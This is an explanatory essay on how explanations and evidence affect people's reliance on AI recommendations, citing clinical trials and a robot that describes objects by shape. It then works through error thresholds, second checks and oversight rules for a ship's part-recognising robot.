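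Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted right advice more often when it came with a written explanation (74.6%, up from 69.9%). They rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference was not significant.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the stakes. Suppose both changes are real and an agent is right 95% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, explanations would lead people to accept about 45 more pieces of right advice and about one more piece of wrong advice. That is a clear gain if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. It becomes a loss if accepting wrong advice does more than about 39 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which is easy to imagine with a ship's engine.

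Other trials of explanations have had mixed results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a trial by Senoner and colleagues in which explanations made experts more likely both to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which favours verification over explanation, cites a trial of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received biased advice with explanations. In the original report, Jabbour and colleagues give a drop of 11.3 points for the same advice without explanations, so the explanations don't appear to have caused the drop, but they did little to prevent it.

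People also sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such research, finds that clinicians often can't reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and that explanations have mixed effects. Concept explanations seem worth having when users can check the concepts, but nobody should rely on them to reveal an agent's mistakes.

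### When a robot describes what it sees

Most of these trials used medical images or simple classification tasks. *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and found that few involved users in studying trust. Robots that describe objects to people have been tested this way even less.

In *Generating Human-Understandable Descriptions of Novel Objects for Verbal Interactions with Edge-Based Robots*, a 2026 study from Tufts University, Schneider, Krause and colleagues built a robot that describes unfamiliar objects by their shape. From a depth image, a network estimates 24 numbers that give the position, size and roundness of up to three parts. Templates turn the numbers into a sentence, such as "The object is a long rod with a disk at the bottom." The designers chose what each number means, so the numbers are motivated features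 even though a network estimates them.

The researchers gave 100 people a description and four photographs, and people picked the right object 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another 50 people read descriptions by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model told not to name the objects, and were right 79.75% of the time. Drawings of the estimated shapes scored 97%.

People can evidently understand these descriptions, at least for the eight objects in the test. But the study measured identification, and nobody had to decide whether to trust the robot or act on a wrong description. A true description can also be too vague. If a thermostat and a pressure switch had the same shape, the robot would describe both in the same words. The robot can decline to answer when its reconstructed shape differs too much from the depth measurements, but both parts would pass that check.

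### One robot and three jobs

How much evidence people need before relying on the agent depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* cites a review that reached a similar conclusion for medicine. According to the review, accurate but opaque models can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk treatment needs reasons that people can interpret.

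Suppose Daniel's ship has a robot that recognises parts with a learned network, and the crew wants to know when they can skip a three-minute check of the part number. If the check would catch every mistake, skipping it saves time on average when

p × L < c,

where p is the chance that the robot has the wrong part, L is the time lost if it does, and c is the time the check takes. The highest acceptable error rate is therefore c / L.

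During a stock count, a wrong part wastes 15 minutes, so the robot could be wrong up to 20% of the time. During a repair in port, a wrong part wastes five hours, so the limit is 1%. If the robot fits the part itself at sea, a mistake could disable the engine and cause a delay of at least 500 hours, which lowers the limit to 0.01%. Someone could also get hurt, so the limit should be even lower.

The table proposes a standard for each job. The requirements in each column add to those on its left.

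| | Stock count | Repair in port | Fitting a part at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate without a check | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Evidence on the concept link | Labelled photographs of the parts | Tests with lookalikes, unfamiliar parts and different shelves | Tests of which information in the vector changes the answer |
| Evidence on missing concepts | None | Accuracy with the named concepts alone and with the full vector | A search for unnamed information that separates right answers from wrong ones |
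| Evidence on performance | 15 trials without an error | 300 trials without an error, in the ship's own lighting | A second check that misses at most 1% of the robot's mistakes |
| When the robot defers to a person | No stored part is a close match | More than one name remains plausible | Always, before it fits the part |
| What its explanation must admit | It judged by appearance | Which other parts are plausible, and how much the named reasons leave unexplained | Which conditions nobody has tested |
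| What reopens the decision | A new vision network, or frequent recounts | New suppliers, new lighting, or two wrong parts in 100 jobs | Any wrong part that gets past either check |

The numbers of trials come from the 3/n limit for tests without an error. For the job at sea, that would mean 30,000 trials, which no ship could run. With a part-number scanner as a second check, the crew could reach the same limit with far less work. If the robot picks the wrong part at most 1% of the time, and the scanner misses at most 1% of those mistakes, a wrong part gets through at most 0.01% of the time. The crew could test the scanner by giving it 300 wrong parts of the kinds that fool the robot.

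Those parts have to be realistic. If the scanner missed 10% of the robot's actual mistakes, the combined error rate could be 0.1%, ten times the limit. If a supplier stamped a thermostat's number on a pressure switch, neither check would catch the mislabeling, so the crew should also test how a new part responds to heat before starting the engine.

Asking Daniel is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because seeing the robot's answer may sway his. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, as a robot's might be during its first weeks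 on board. Daniel should therefore identify the part and write down his answer before he sees the robot's.

The robot's explanation should state its limits in words Daniel can use. For the repair in port, it might read: "This is probably a thermostat, but it could be a pressure switch. I recognised it by its overall appearance. The metal housing and round dial fit both parts." If the explanation listed only the housing and the dial, it would be true, but Daniel might take it as proof that the part was a thermostat.

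Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sets out six conditions for acting responsibly on software that nobody fully understands: a limited scope with stated assumptions, evidence people can inspect, a responsible person, visible unknowns, the ability to act on what people know, and upkeep as things change. The table covers most of these, but it doesn't name a responsible person or give anyone the power to intervene. On this ship, the chief engineer could approve each job in writing, and Daniel should be able to stop the robot without asking permission.

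Upkeep is easy to neglect while the robot is doing well. All three decisions have to be made again whenever the robot gets a new vision network, because the opticon's stored vectors came from the old one and may no longer match the same parts. Error counts are harder to interpret. If the robot's true error rate were 1%, chance alone would produce two or more wrong parts in 100 repairs about a quarter of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time. Two should prompt a review, during which Daniel checks every part, and four should end unchecked use until the robot passes new trials.
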